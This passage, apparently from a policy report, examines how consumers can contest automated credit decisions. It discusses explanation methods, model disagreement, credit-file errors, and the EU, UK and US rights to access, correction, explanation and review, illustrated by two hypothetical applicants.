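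A third method, *Anchors*, looks for a few conditions that practically fix the model's decision, whatever the other inputs are. A smaller tree that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on the German data refused everyone whose current account was in a poor state and whose loan ran for more than 31 months. Suppose a customer believes that people in certain savings categories deserve approval even for loans that long. Ten records in the training data met both sets of conditions, and for those ten the tree and the belief cannot both be right. The customer learns something about her own case only if she meets both sets of conditions too. But then her belief, if correct, already proves that her refusal was wrong, without the anchor.

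Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that these methods can establish only *somewhere contestability*, meaning that the model decides wrongly about someone with similar features, or the still weaker *somewhere inaccuracy*, meaning that one of its nearby estimates is inaccurate. Almost every model has such errors. The argument also assumes that the customer's intuition is correct, which it may not be. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and any threshold will separate some people who are nearly identical.

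### When equally good models disagree

Evidence about the decision itself has to come from elsewhere. One source is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that are about equally accurate overall disagree about particular people. Developers have to choose a credit model's type, its settings, and the random numbers that start its training, and different choices can produce such disagreements. Some of these choices reflect knowledge of lending, but others are conventional or arbitrary.

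Suppose that Ben's lender trains 100 equally good models, and that 35 approve him and 65 refuse him. If the correct decision is to refuse him, 35 of the models are wrong. If the correct decision is to approve him, 65 are wrong. At least 35 are wrong either way, so a lender that picked one of them at random had at least a 35% chance of picking a model that is wrong about Ben. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this as a general bound:

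**Chance of picking a model that is wrong about a person ≥ the smaller of the share of models that approve and the share that refuse**

The figure of 0.35 is a lower bound on the error rate of the procedure that picked a model for Ben, not the probability that his refusal is a mistake. If his true probability of repaying is 0.62, the 35 models that approve him are wrong, and his refusal is certainly correct on his features. The bound would also be 0.35 if 65 models had approved him and 35 had refused him, although his complaint would then look much stronger. To find the probability that his refusal is wrong, we would also need to know how likely he was to deserve approval before we saw the models' decisions.

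Agreement among the models is not conclusive either. They all learn from the same data and can share its errors, so the bound can be zero when every model is wrong. The bound also assumes that the person's recorded features are correct. With the false collection on file, all 100 models might refuse Ana. A small set of models also usually understates the disagreement. If half of all equally good models would approve an applicant and half would refuse, a lender that trained only five would report a bound of about 0.31 on average, instead of 0.50.

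Freiesleben and colleagues say that predictive multiplicity can warrant a reversal unless the lender has a good reason to think its chosen model superior. That seems too strong for a case like Ben's, because a vote of 65 to 35 for refusal gives little reason to approve him, though it gives a better reason to review his application again. Ben scored 0.62 against a threshold of 0.80, so 35 models could approve him only if the models' estimates varied widely, which suggests that the data contain little about people like him. A reviewer who gathered more information might learn a lot. The models could also split over an applicant who scored 0.79, but only because all their estimates were close to the threshold, and in that case more information might change little.

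The paper recommends that lenders tell applicants how much equally good models disagreed about them. The lender would have to draw the set of models at random and without regard to the applicant's features.

### False entries and missing facts

Ana has a stronger argument than Ben. If she can prove that the debt was never hers, and the lender's model approves her without it, the refusal was wrong by the lender's own method. The proof in Freiesleben and colleagues assumes that the model is correct, but a lender that relied on the model to refuse her cannot credibly deny that. To make the argument, she needs to see the facts the lender has on file and run a what-if query with the corrected ones. The same argument works against a robo-adviser that has recorded a client's answers wrongly.

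Correcting a false entry does not always change the decision. If Ana used 0.45 of her credit limit instead of 0.30, removing the collection would raise her probability from 0.51 to 0.78, and the lender would still refuse her. She could demand a correct file, but she could not use the error to demand the loan.

Ben cannot call his file false, but he may be able to show that it leaves something out. Suppose he fell behind on his debt during a long stay in hospital and has since gone back to work. The scorecard has no feature for illness. Freiesleben and colleagues call a missing fact like this *overruling evidence* if taking it into account would move the probability across the threshold. They compare it to the drafts and handwritten notes that a student might show a professor who suspects her of cheating. They rely on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all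 the available evidence.

The lender has no model that includes hospital stays, so nobody can look up how one affects Ben's probability of repaying. Ben has to explain why the stay matters and by how much, and he and the lender end up negotiating.

Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a theorem that decisions based on more evidence contain, on average, no more normative errors. This is true at a threshold of 0.5, where both kinds of error count equally, but it can fail at a threshold of 0.80. Suppose 100 similar applicants each have a 0.82 probability of repaying. The lender approves them all, and 18 default. New evidence then splits them into 50 people with a probability of 0.90 and 50 with 0.74. The lender approves the safer 50, of whom 5 default, and refuses the others, of whom 37 would have repaid. Its errors rise from 18 to 42. If a repaid loan earns 500 and a default costs 2,000, its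 profit also rises, from 5,000 to 12,500.

At a strict threshold, then, more evidence increases the lender's profits but may lead it to reject good borrowers. An appeals process would mostly protect applicants from this, since people volunteer only the facts that help them. A lender is right to be cautious about those facts for the same reason. Ben will mention the hospital stay, but he may not mention another debt that the bureau has missed.

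### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

How much evidence a customer needs depends on what she is asking for. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish a *triggering standard*, under which evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough to start a review, from an *overturn standard*, under which the evidence must justify reversing the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, which removes much of the apparent conflict over explanations. The German applicant who could have got a loan by asking for 38 more has not proved that the refusal was wrong, but any sensible lender would review it.

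Applied to the evidence discussed so far, the two standards give roughly these results:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Enough for a review? | Enough for a reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition | An error about someone similar | Yes, if the conflict is glaring | No |
| 35 of 100 equally good models approve | At least 35 models are wrong about this person | Yes | Not by itself |
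| A false entry whose removal changes the decision | The decision is wrong by the lender's own model | Yes | Yes |
| A relevant fact that the model ignores | The estimate rests on incomplete evidence | Yes | Only if it clearly moves the person across the threshold |

Even under the lower standard, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactual explanations. Every refusal has many true ones, and the lender chooses which to give. It could truthfully tell Ana that she would have got the loan with an income a little over 82,000, and she would not suspect a false debt, but if it told her that she would have got the loan without the collection, she would know at once that her record was wrong. In Huang and Grote's own example, a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. Such errors are random, so no rule for choosing explanations will reliably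 point to them, and a lender may also prefer explanations that hide its mistakes. Huang and Grote recommend simply showing the woman her record and asking whether it is right.

Counterfactual explanations are more useful against discrimination. An applicant who can show that the model would have approved her if she were white, with everything else the same, has grounds to demand a reversal. She may also have to test combinations of characteristics, because a model can favour white men without favouring white people or men in general. Testing every combination takes three queries for two yes-or-no characteristics and 31 for five. Explanations meant for recourse do not help here because they concern things the applicant can change, such as her savings, while discrimination usually concerns characteristics she cannot change.

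A different approach is to ask whether the lender followed its rules. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies translate the law and their own policies into precise rules before they deploy a system, then check any contested decision against those rules. Its example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. A suitable rule might require the airline to sell all its cheaper seats before offering more expensive ones.

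Whether a decision passes such a test is easier to settle than whether someone would have repaid a loan. But Ana's refusal could pass unless the lender also had a rule about checking disputed entries. The proposal's demand for records is useful under any standard, because nobody can examine a decision later unless the company has kept the inputs and the version of the model behind it.

### What 168 legal cases can tell us

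All this assumes that customers can get the evidence. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that they usually cannot, and that laws and research have focused too much on explaining decisions. He describes five ways in which a challenge can fail. The person may not know why the company made the decision, or may have an explanation but no way to check it. Someone who does have evidence may have nowhere to take it, or may reach an appeals body that has no clear standards. Finally, a person may win but get no correction, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves it on file.

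Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas ranging from hiring to policing, and recorded how much evidence the challengers had obtained. "Full" access meant the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. "Partial" access meant the outputs or patterns in them. By his totals, 120 cases had been resolved. The list of cases that he published gives slightly different numbers:

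| Access to evidence | Successes in the published totals | Successes in the list of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 11 | 1 of 14 |
| Partial | 56 of 58 | 48 of 49 |
| Full | 45 of 51 | 46 of 52 |

Challengers with full access did a little worse than those with partial access because of six cases against online platforms. Stewart attributes all six losses to the platforms' legal immunity, chiefly under Section 230, an American law that shields them from liability for what users post. The challengers lost even though the courts had examined the platforms' algorithms in detail.

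The quality of the company's explanation made almost no difference. Among challengers who had evidence, between 92% and 94% succeeded whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. Four cases are very few, but the result fits the theory that an explanation nobody can check is weak support for a claim that the decision was wrong.

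The credit cases cannot confirm the pattern. Stewart lists 28 cases on credit, insurance and consumer matters, 19 of them resolved. He counts all 19 as successes, and the challengers had some access to evidence in each. The four cases without access are all still open, so there is nothing to compare the successes with.

Some of the 19 are also odd examples of success in contesting a decision, and few began with an individual trying to reverse a refusal. They include the Apple Card inquiry, in which the New York regulator found no unlawful discrimination, and a "no-action letter", in which a regulator says it does not intend to act against a company. Others concern hidden fees on food deliveries and Facebook's use of facial recognition.

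A wider problem with the method is that Stewart coded every case himself. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he reached the same verdict on access in 47. This shows only that he was consistent, and a second coder might have classified the cases differently.

His rule for borderline cases is a bigger concern. He coded the challengers' access as partial if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as none if their claims remained general. People with specific, testable claims are more likely to win however they got them, so the rule itself creates part of the link between access and winning. Three lost cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, add to the doubt, because he discusses them as defeats despite access to evidence but lists the challengers as having had none.

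The sample is also far from random. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and plaintiffs who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. The strength of a case may explain both why a plaintiff won access and why the plaintiff won in court. Government agencies, which can often demand documents, had access in all their resolved cases. Stewart accepts that the association "almost certainly reflects selection effects" and does not claim that access causes success. He relies instead on a persuasive argument from fairness that does not depend on the 168 cases: a claim should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the claimant never saw the evidence.

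### A right to ask "what if"

Stewart proposes a legal right to what-if queries. For 30 days after an adverse decision, the customer could request access to a test version of the system and submit up to 50 altered applications. The system would return a score, a measure of its uncertainty and a percentile rank for each one, but no weights or training data. The company would have to use the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the customer's favour.

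In 2014, the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale suggested letting consumers enter "hypothetical alterations" to their credit histories and see the effects, as Wachter and colleagues note. Huang and Grote also favour letting the customer choose a limited number of queries, partly because the lender could then no longer pick the explanations that suited it.

Stewart designed his tests mainly to catch models whose decisions depend on irrelevant details. A lender's score should not depend on how someone formats an address, for example. If changing such a detail reversed the decision or moved the applicant by more than 15 percentile points, the applicant could appeal and the company would have to justify the difference. Stewart admits that people will argue over which details should be irrelevant. He imagines lenders objecting that stating pay by the hour instead of by the year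 matters because hourly workers have different risks.

Ana's problem is different, because a lender should take debt collections into account. She needs only proof that the entry is false and one query with the collection removed.

The limit of 50 queries is meant to stop people from copying the model. It may work for a complicated model, but four well-chosen queries that returned exact scores would reveal all four weights in Ana's scorecard. For an honest customer, the harder problem is knowing what to ask. Someone who has never seen her file may use her queries on income and savings and never think to ask about a debt she doesn't know about. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers with legal and statistical knowledge to help people choose their queries, which would cost much more than an automatic explanation. Stewart wants a standard set of tests to be run on request, and expects few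 people to ask because Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit reports, equal to about 4% of those who use credit.

Both proposals leave open how well ordinary customers would spot an error, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has tested by experiment. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law already gives people some right to what-if queries and to the other evidence they describe. But a query can show only that Ana was refused the loan because of the collection. To prove that the debt was never hers, she needs something like a letter from the debt collector.

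## What may customers in the EU and the UK see, correct and have reviewed?

Ana has to find out that there is a debt on her file before she can ask a debt collector for a letter. If she lives in the EU, she can find out under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has governed almost every organisation that handles personal data. The GDPR gives her much weaker rights concerning the model that used the debt. Two court judgments and some newer laws deal with explanations and reviews. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions.

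### One's own file

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and Article 16 entitles them to have inaccurate data corrected. Ana therefore has read access to her file. She also has indirect write access, because she can require the bureau to correct inaccurate entries, though she can't edit them herself.

Article 5 also helps Ana, because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to be able to show that they do, whereas it is hard for a person to prove that they never owed a debt. A bureau that has only a name and an amount from the debt collector is in a weak position if she disputes the entry.

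Customers can access data that a company generates about them, including their credit profiles, but scores are harder to correct. Ben may object to his score of 0.62, but it is an estimate, and if the lender calculated it properly from true facts, it isn't clear what an accurate replacement would be.

The weights and the threshold are not data about Ana, so neither article entitles her to a copy of them. She also cannot inspect the training data, which consist of other people's records. If she once borrowed from the same lender and could still be identified in those data, she could ask for her own record. Clients of a robo-adviser can see and correct the answers it has recorded for them.

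### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The EU's highest court reads this as a prohibition that applies even if the person does not invoke the right. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

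Lenders can therefore automate their decisions, but a lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer have a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Article 15 also entitles the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

These rights are less clear when two companies share the work, as in the case of a German woman whom the court papers call OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but said the features and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The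 data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, rejected the bureau's argument. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refuses a consumer whose score is too low. On those facts, calculating the score was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one for a decision it hadn't made, and the bank would generally not have had the information.

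The judgment deals with one of the excuses that made it hard to find anyone responsible for Ana's refusal. It applies to whoever calculates the score, which in her case is the lender or its vendor, and not to a bureau that only passes on a false entry. Whether it applies also depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score. Ana's lender refuses everyone below 0.80, so the judgment plainly applies, but a bank that treated scores as one factor among several could argue that it doesn't. A customer would find that hard to dispute without seeing how the bank had treated other applicants.

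The threshold poses a similar difficulty. A bureau might be able to tell an applicant that her score would have been 0.85 without a debt collection, but not whether the bank would have lent to her at 0.85. She would have to ask the bank, which owes her an explanation under Article 15 only if its own decision was automated too.

According to the judgment, German law also allowed a lender to use a score that took unpaid debts into account only if each debt met one of five conditions. One condition was that a court had confirmed the debt, another that the debtor had acknowledged it, and a third that the debtor had received two written demands and a warning about credit bureaus and had not disputed the debt. Ana's false debt would probably have met none of the five. A rule like this protects people who never think to ask for an explanation. However, the German court seriously doubted that the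 provision was compatible with the GDPR.

### Why the formula is not an explanation

The GDPR does not say what counts as "meaningful information" about a decision. The answer came from a dispute in Vienna over a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator refused the contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

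CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency claimed trade secrecy but lost in court in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that this was enough. There were also signs that the agency had given her false information, because the score it sent her suggested very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

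A second Austrian court then asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed, among other things, the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

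With the equivalent list for her own scorecard, Ana could redo the lender's arithmetic and see for herself that the collection was decisive.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt the list. It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the agency had used, however complex the system was. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

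That amounts to a what-if query in which the company may choose the question. Huang and Grote worried that a lender with this choice could tell Ana about her income and never mention the debt. The judgment reduces the risk, because the explanation must show her which of her data the lender used, including the collection, and she could get a copy of the entry separately. It does not entitle her to run her own queries, so it only partly supports Freiesleben and colleagues' argument that EU law already gives people some right to do so. An explanation of the procedure "actually applied" also need not mention the equally accurate models that the lender could have used, so Ben would not learn that 35 out of 100 would have approved him.

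The Court was mainly concerned with whether CK could understand an explanation, while the Austrian court also wanted her to be able to check it. These aims call for different information. Most customers can do little with a formula, but it is the best way for an expert or a consumer group to test whether a simple explanation is true. CK had good reason to want such a test. The Court answered that she could demand the profile the operator had really used, and that the agency would have to explain why it differed from the one it had sent her.

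### Who may see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, a country cannot decide in advance that trade secrets outweigh the right of access. A company that believes an explanation would disclose trade secrets or other people's personal data has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see.

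A judge or regulator can therefore see weights, and even other applicants' scores, when the customer can't. This partly answers Stewart's objection that people can't check the explanations they receive, since someone independent can check for them. But the process is very slow. The judgment came more than five years after CK had first won in court, and it sent the dispute back to Vienna. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract. A regulator that examined a bureau's formula on its own initiative could help everyone the bureau scores, which seems a better use of the same expertise.

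### A second look by a person

The GDPR's right to human intervention covers only fully automated decisions. If an employee glances at an applicant's score before confirming the result, the lender can argue that a person decided. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on credit agreements for consumers* (2023) closes most of this loophole, because its safeguards apply whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data.

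A customer can then ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated part and its effect on the decision. She can also express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the refusal. The lender must tell refused applicants that it used automated processing, that they have a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. The preamble adds that the explanation should cover the "main variables", but doesn't mention their weights.

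The Directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including "buy now, pay later" schemes offered by third parties, but not mortgages. EU countries had to pass laws implementing it by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). If a country is late, customers there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private lender and have to rely on the GDPR instead.

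Some of the provisions most useful to Ana cover credit databases. If a lender refuses an application because of a credit database search, it must tell the applicant the result of the search, free of charge, along with details of the database and the categories of data it took into account. Countries must also provide a complaints procedure for people who dispute a database's contents.

Under another provision, consumers must be told within 30 days when a database registers that they are behind on repaying credit, so Ana might have been warned before she applied. But an old gym membership or electricity bill may not count as credit, and if the debt collector had confused Ana with someone else, the warning might have gone to that person.

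Article 18 defines the right to a review less exactly than the right to an explanation. It sets no deadline for the review and does not say what the reviewer must examine. A reviewer who sees only a score of 0.62 will probably confirm it. But the lender must keep the information it based the assessment on, so a conscientious reviewer could look up the collection and ask for proof.

The European Parliament and Council state in the Directive's preamble that a review need not lead to credit, and that lenders remain free to turn down people they have assessed favourably. The Directive forbids lending unless the assessment indicates that the customer is likely to meet her obligations, but Article 18 attaches no probability to "likely", so a lender can still choose a threshold of 0.80 or 0.90.

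### The AI Act's uncertain right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk because, according to the preamble to the credit directive, they determine people's access to money and to essential services such as housing and electricity. Under Article 86 of the Act, someone affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the company using it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

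Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took part, unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. It does not give customers a right to correct anything or to have the decision reviewed.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right and for most of the duties on high-risk systems. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These include the duties on human oversight and the quality of training data. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, and its date did not change.

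A customer could therefore argue that she has had the right under Article 86 since August. The article refers to the systems listed in the Act's third annex, which include credit scoring. A lender could reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027.

Another amendment seems to strengthen the lender's position. Under the new Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On its face, that excludes every credit model now in use, and a lender could keep its model excluded indefinitely by never redesigning it. Whether a model stays excluded may depend largely on if re-estimating its weights from new data counts as a significant design change. The European Commission's guidance on which systems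 are high-risk was still a draft in August, according to the lawyer Kowalski (2026).

Consumer borrowers can already seek explanations under the GDPR and the credit directive, so they lose less from the delay than it might seem. The July regulation does not change the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Sargeant's *Mind the Gap* noted in January 2026 that a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would simplify Article 22 of the GDPR.

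### Britain's lighter rules

Sargeant, a legal scholar at Cambridge, is more worried about Britain. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June that year, replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles drop the general prohibition on fully automated decisions and keep the strictest limits only for decisions that use "special category" data, such as health or ethnic origin. A lender with a scorecard like Ana's can automate its refusals by default.

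It must still tell customers about significant automated decisions, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards are close to what an EU lender owes a customer when it relies on the contract exception, so the end of the prohibition may change less for Ana than it first appears.

The definition of an automated decision matters more. The British safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement", but the Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers may clarify it later. Sargeant fears that firms will add token reviewers to escape the rules. If a clerk spent half a minute on Ana's application and confirmed the score, her lender could claim that the safeguards did not apply. The GDPR's word "solely" creates the same problem, but the SCHUFA judgment and the credit directive have reduced it in the EU.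 Neither binds British courts, because both came after Brexit.

Sargeant also objects that focusing on special category data overlooks discrimination through apparently harmless features that stand in for sensitive ones. The government conceded that the reform would probably increase automated decision-making and could lead to discrimination, but considered the risk justified by the economic benefits. Sargeant's other objection is that the safeguards are procedural, so a customer may get general information when she needs to know why the lender refused her application.

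She proposes a right to specific reasons for any adverse credit decision, whether a person, a model or both made it. The idea comes from American law, and she would put it in consumer protection rules instead of data protection law. Its advantage is that nobody would have to argue about how much the clerk contributed. If the lender had to state that a debt collection was a main reason for the refusal, Ana would know what to check. But reasons alone wouldn't get her a review or show Ben whether the weight on his collection was too large.

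### What Ana and Ben can do

The rules give customers far more access to their own data than to the model:

| Rule | Customer's own data | Weights and threshold | Training data | Review by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 16 | See and correct | Explanation of automated decisions; an authority or court may see more | At most, the customer's own record | No |
| GDPR Article 22 | Nothing further | Nothing further | No | If the decision is fully automated |
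| Consumer Credit Directive | Details of the database behind a refusal; complaints procedure | Explanation of the logic | No | If any part of the assessment is automated |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Main elements of the decision, if the right applies yet | No | No |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Nothing further | Information about the decision, perhaps only general | No | If no person was meaningfully involved |

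In an EU country that has put the directive into effect, the lender that refused Ana must tell her which database it relied on. She can get a copy of her file from the bureau, find the collection, and demand its removal. She can then ask the lender to review its decision using the corrected file, which gives her a probability of 0.85. The lender isn't obliged to approve her, but it would be refusing someone who qualifies under its own method, and she could ask it to explain why.

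She has to get the bureau to correct her file and also ask the lender to review its decision, because doing one does not achieve the other. In Britain she can correct the file in the same way, but her right to a review depends on what the clerk did.

Ben gets less from these rules. His file is accurate, so he has nothing to correct. He can learn that the collection and his card balances counted against him, and perhaps how much clearing the balances would help, but that is only recourse. None of these rules lets him change the weight of −1.2 or the threshold of 0.80, even if he thinks they are too harsh.

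Ben's best hope is to explain that he missed payments because he was in hospital, since he has a right to give his point of view and ask for a review. But the credit directive prohibits the use of special categories of data to assess creditworthiness, and its preamble gives health data as an example. The rule is meant to protect people like Ben from lenders who would hold an illness against them, but it may also prevent a lender from counting the illness in his favour.

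He could try to make the same case without mentioning his health. Payslips and bank statements would show that his income stopped for some months and then resumed, and the directive allows lenders to use evidence of income. The reviewer would still have to judge how much that improves his chance of repaying, and could lawfully refuse him again.

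## What may customers in the United States and elsewhere see, correct and have reviewed?

Customers in the United States depend mainly on two federal laws from the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and dispute the information a credit bureau holds about them. Neither law requires a lender to reconsider its decision. Colorado will add a right to a review on 1 January 2027, and South Korea lets customers ask for a new score.

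### The reasons for a refusal

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, it has 30 days to reply. It owes her reasons whether a person or a model made the decision. Sargeant would like Britain to adopt this American idea.

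The lender has to give Ana its specific principal reasons. It can't just tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be features that the scoring system used, and giving more than four is unlikely to help.

The lender therefore needs a way to rank the features. One method in the commentary is to compare the applicant, feature by feature, with the average applicant who scored at or just above the threshold. Suppose that these applicants earn 53,000 on average and use 0.28 of their credit limits, and that 5% of them have a debt collection on file. On the invented scorecard, the comparison with Ana is:

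| Feature | Ana | Average near the threshold | Effect on Ana's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in thousands | 60 | 53 | +0.28 |
| Share of credit limit used | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.06 |
| Debt collection on file | Yes | 5% have one | −1.14 |

The collection comes first by a wide margin, so the notice would alert Ana to a debt she had never heard of. The rule leaves an American lender less room, though still some, to pick the kind of unhelpful explanation that Huang and Grote feared. The commentary also allows lenders to compare an applicant with the average of all applicants. If they earned 75,000 on average, Ana's income would lower her log-odds by 0.60 and become her second reason, although it counted in her favour in the first comparison.

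Both notices would be lawful without stating how much each reason mattered. Ana would still not know that removing the collection would get her the loan. Ben would receive the same notice and could not tell from it whether −1.2 is a reasonable weight.

### Disputing a bureau's file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act tells Ana where to go next. When a bureau's report contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. She then has 60 days to ask that company for a free copy of her file. If she finds the collection and disputes it, the process runs as follows:

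1. Ana tells the bureau that the debt is not hers and sends any evidence she has.
2. Within five business days, the bureau passes the dispute to the debt collector.
3. The collector investigates and reports back.
4. The bureau corrects or deletes the entry if it is wrong or if nobody can verify it. It has 30 days from receiving the dispute, or up to 45 if Ana sends more information in the meantime.
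5. The bureau tells Ana the result. If the entry stays, she can add a short statement to her file.

The third step is the weakest. A collector that has confused Ana with someone else may check the dispute only against its own records and confirm the debt. The law requires a reasonable investigation, and Ana can sue if she doesn't get one. But she can sue the collector for this only if she first disputed the debt through the bureau, so a customer who complains only to the collector may lose that right without knowing it.

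Consumers can dispute information in the bureau's file, which does not include the lender's weights, threshold or training data. They can also obtain a credit score and the main factors that lowered it, but the law does not let them dispute the score as they would dispute a debt. Even if Ana wins her dispute, the lender's model will still give collections a weight of −1.2 for the next applicant.

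An applicant who gets her credit report corrected can ask the bureau to send the correction to any lender that received the report in the past six months, but the lender that refused her has no federal duty to reconsider. In practice, she would have to apply again, and she could still be refused if the lender had raised its threshold in the meantime.

### How often files are wrong

The best evidence on errors is still a study that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, published in 2012. It helped 1,001 randomly selected consumers check their reports from the three national bureaus, and followed what happened when they disputed errors:

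| Outcome | Share of the 1,001 consumers |
|---|---|
| Found at least one possible error that could matter to a lender | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved to a better tier of credit risk | 5% |

About four in five people who disputed something got a change, but only about one in five moved to a better tier. Ana is in this small group, for whom an error can decide whether they get a loan. Most errors resemble the case in which she also used 0.45 of her limit and would have been refused even with a corrected file. Still, five per cent of the roughly 200 million Americans who use credit is about 10 million people.

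In 2015, the Commission followed up with 121 participants who had at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 84 still believed that some of the disputed information was wrong, while 37 had come to accept it. Some entries that remain after a dispute are therefore accurate, but consumers' opinions can't establish how many.

Newer figures are higher but less reliable. In a 2024 Consumer Reports project, 44% of more than 4,000 volunteers found at least one error in their credit reports, and 27% found one they considered serious. People who suspect an error are more likely to volunteer, and nobody checked the claimed errors by following them through a dispute.

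The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, found that the three credit bureaus reported giving relief in nearly 25% of the official complaints it examined from 2019, but under 2% in 2021. Credit files cannot have become that much more accurate in two years. The bureaus had begun to dismiss complaints they suspected credit repair companies of sending, so the figures reflect how the bureaus handled complaints more than how often consumers were right.

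### Federal regulators retreat

In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when they use a complex model. If a lender could not work out why its model had refused someone, it could not lawfully use that model for the decision. In 2023, the bureau also warned lenders against ticking the closest item on a standard checklist when it was not the real reason.

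The CFPB has since become much weaker. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, describes a "sustained campaign" to defund the bureau, fire its staff, halt its supervision and rescind its guidance, including the guidance on refusal notices and AI. Even without that guidance, the Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons, and applicants can sue to enforce this duty. Less supervision may do more damage, because an examiner with access to the model could check whether a plausible notice gives the real reasons for the refusal, while an applicant cannot.

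Bank regulators' revised guidance of April 2026 on managing model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI, according to Better Markets. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, PYMNTS reports.

The change that matters most for weights is the CFPB's November 2025 proposal to remove disparate impact, or discrimination without intent, from Regulation B while keeping the ban on intentional discrimination. An executive order had already directed federal agencies that April to give disparate impact cases low priority. In these cases, a regulator or plaintiff can challenge the weights themselves by arguing that a lender should replace an accurate model with an equally useful one that does less harm. Neither a dispute over a file nor a notice of reasons can achieve this. Some state laws still allow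 disparate impact claims, as New York's did in the Apple Card case.

In November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that lenders who judge applicants by their rent and job histories may end up discriminating by proxy, according to PYMNTS. For instance, a model might reward an unbroken employment history. If women in the training data took more breaks to raise children, the model would tend to give women lower scores even without using sex as a feature. The women's records could all be accurate, so disputing them would not fix the problem.

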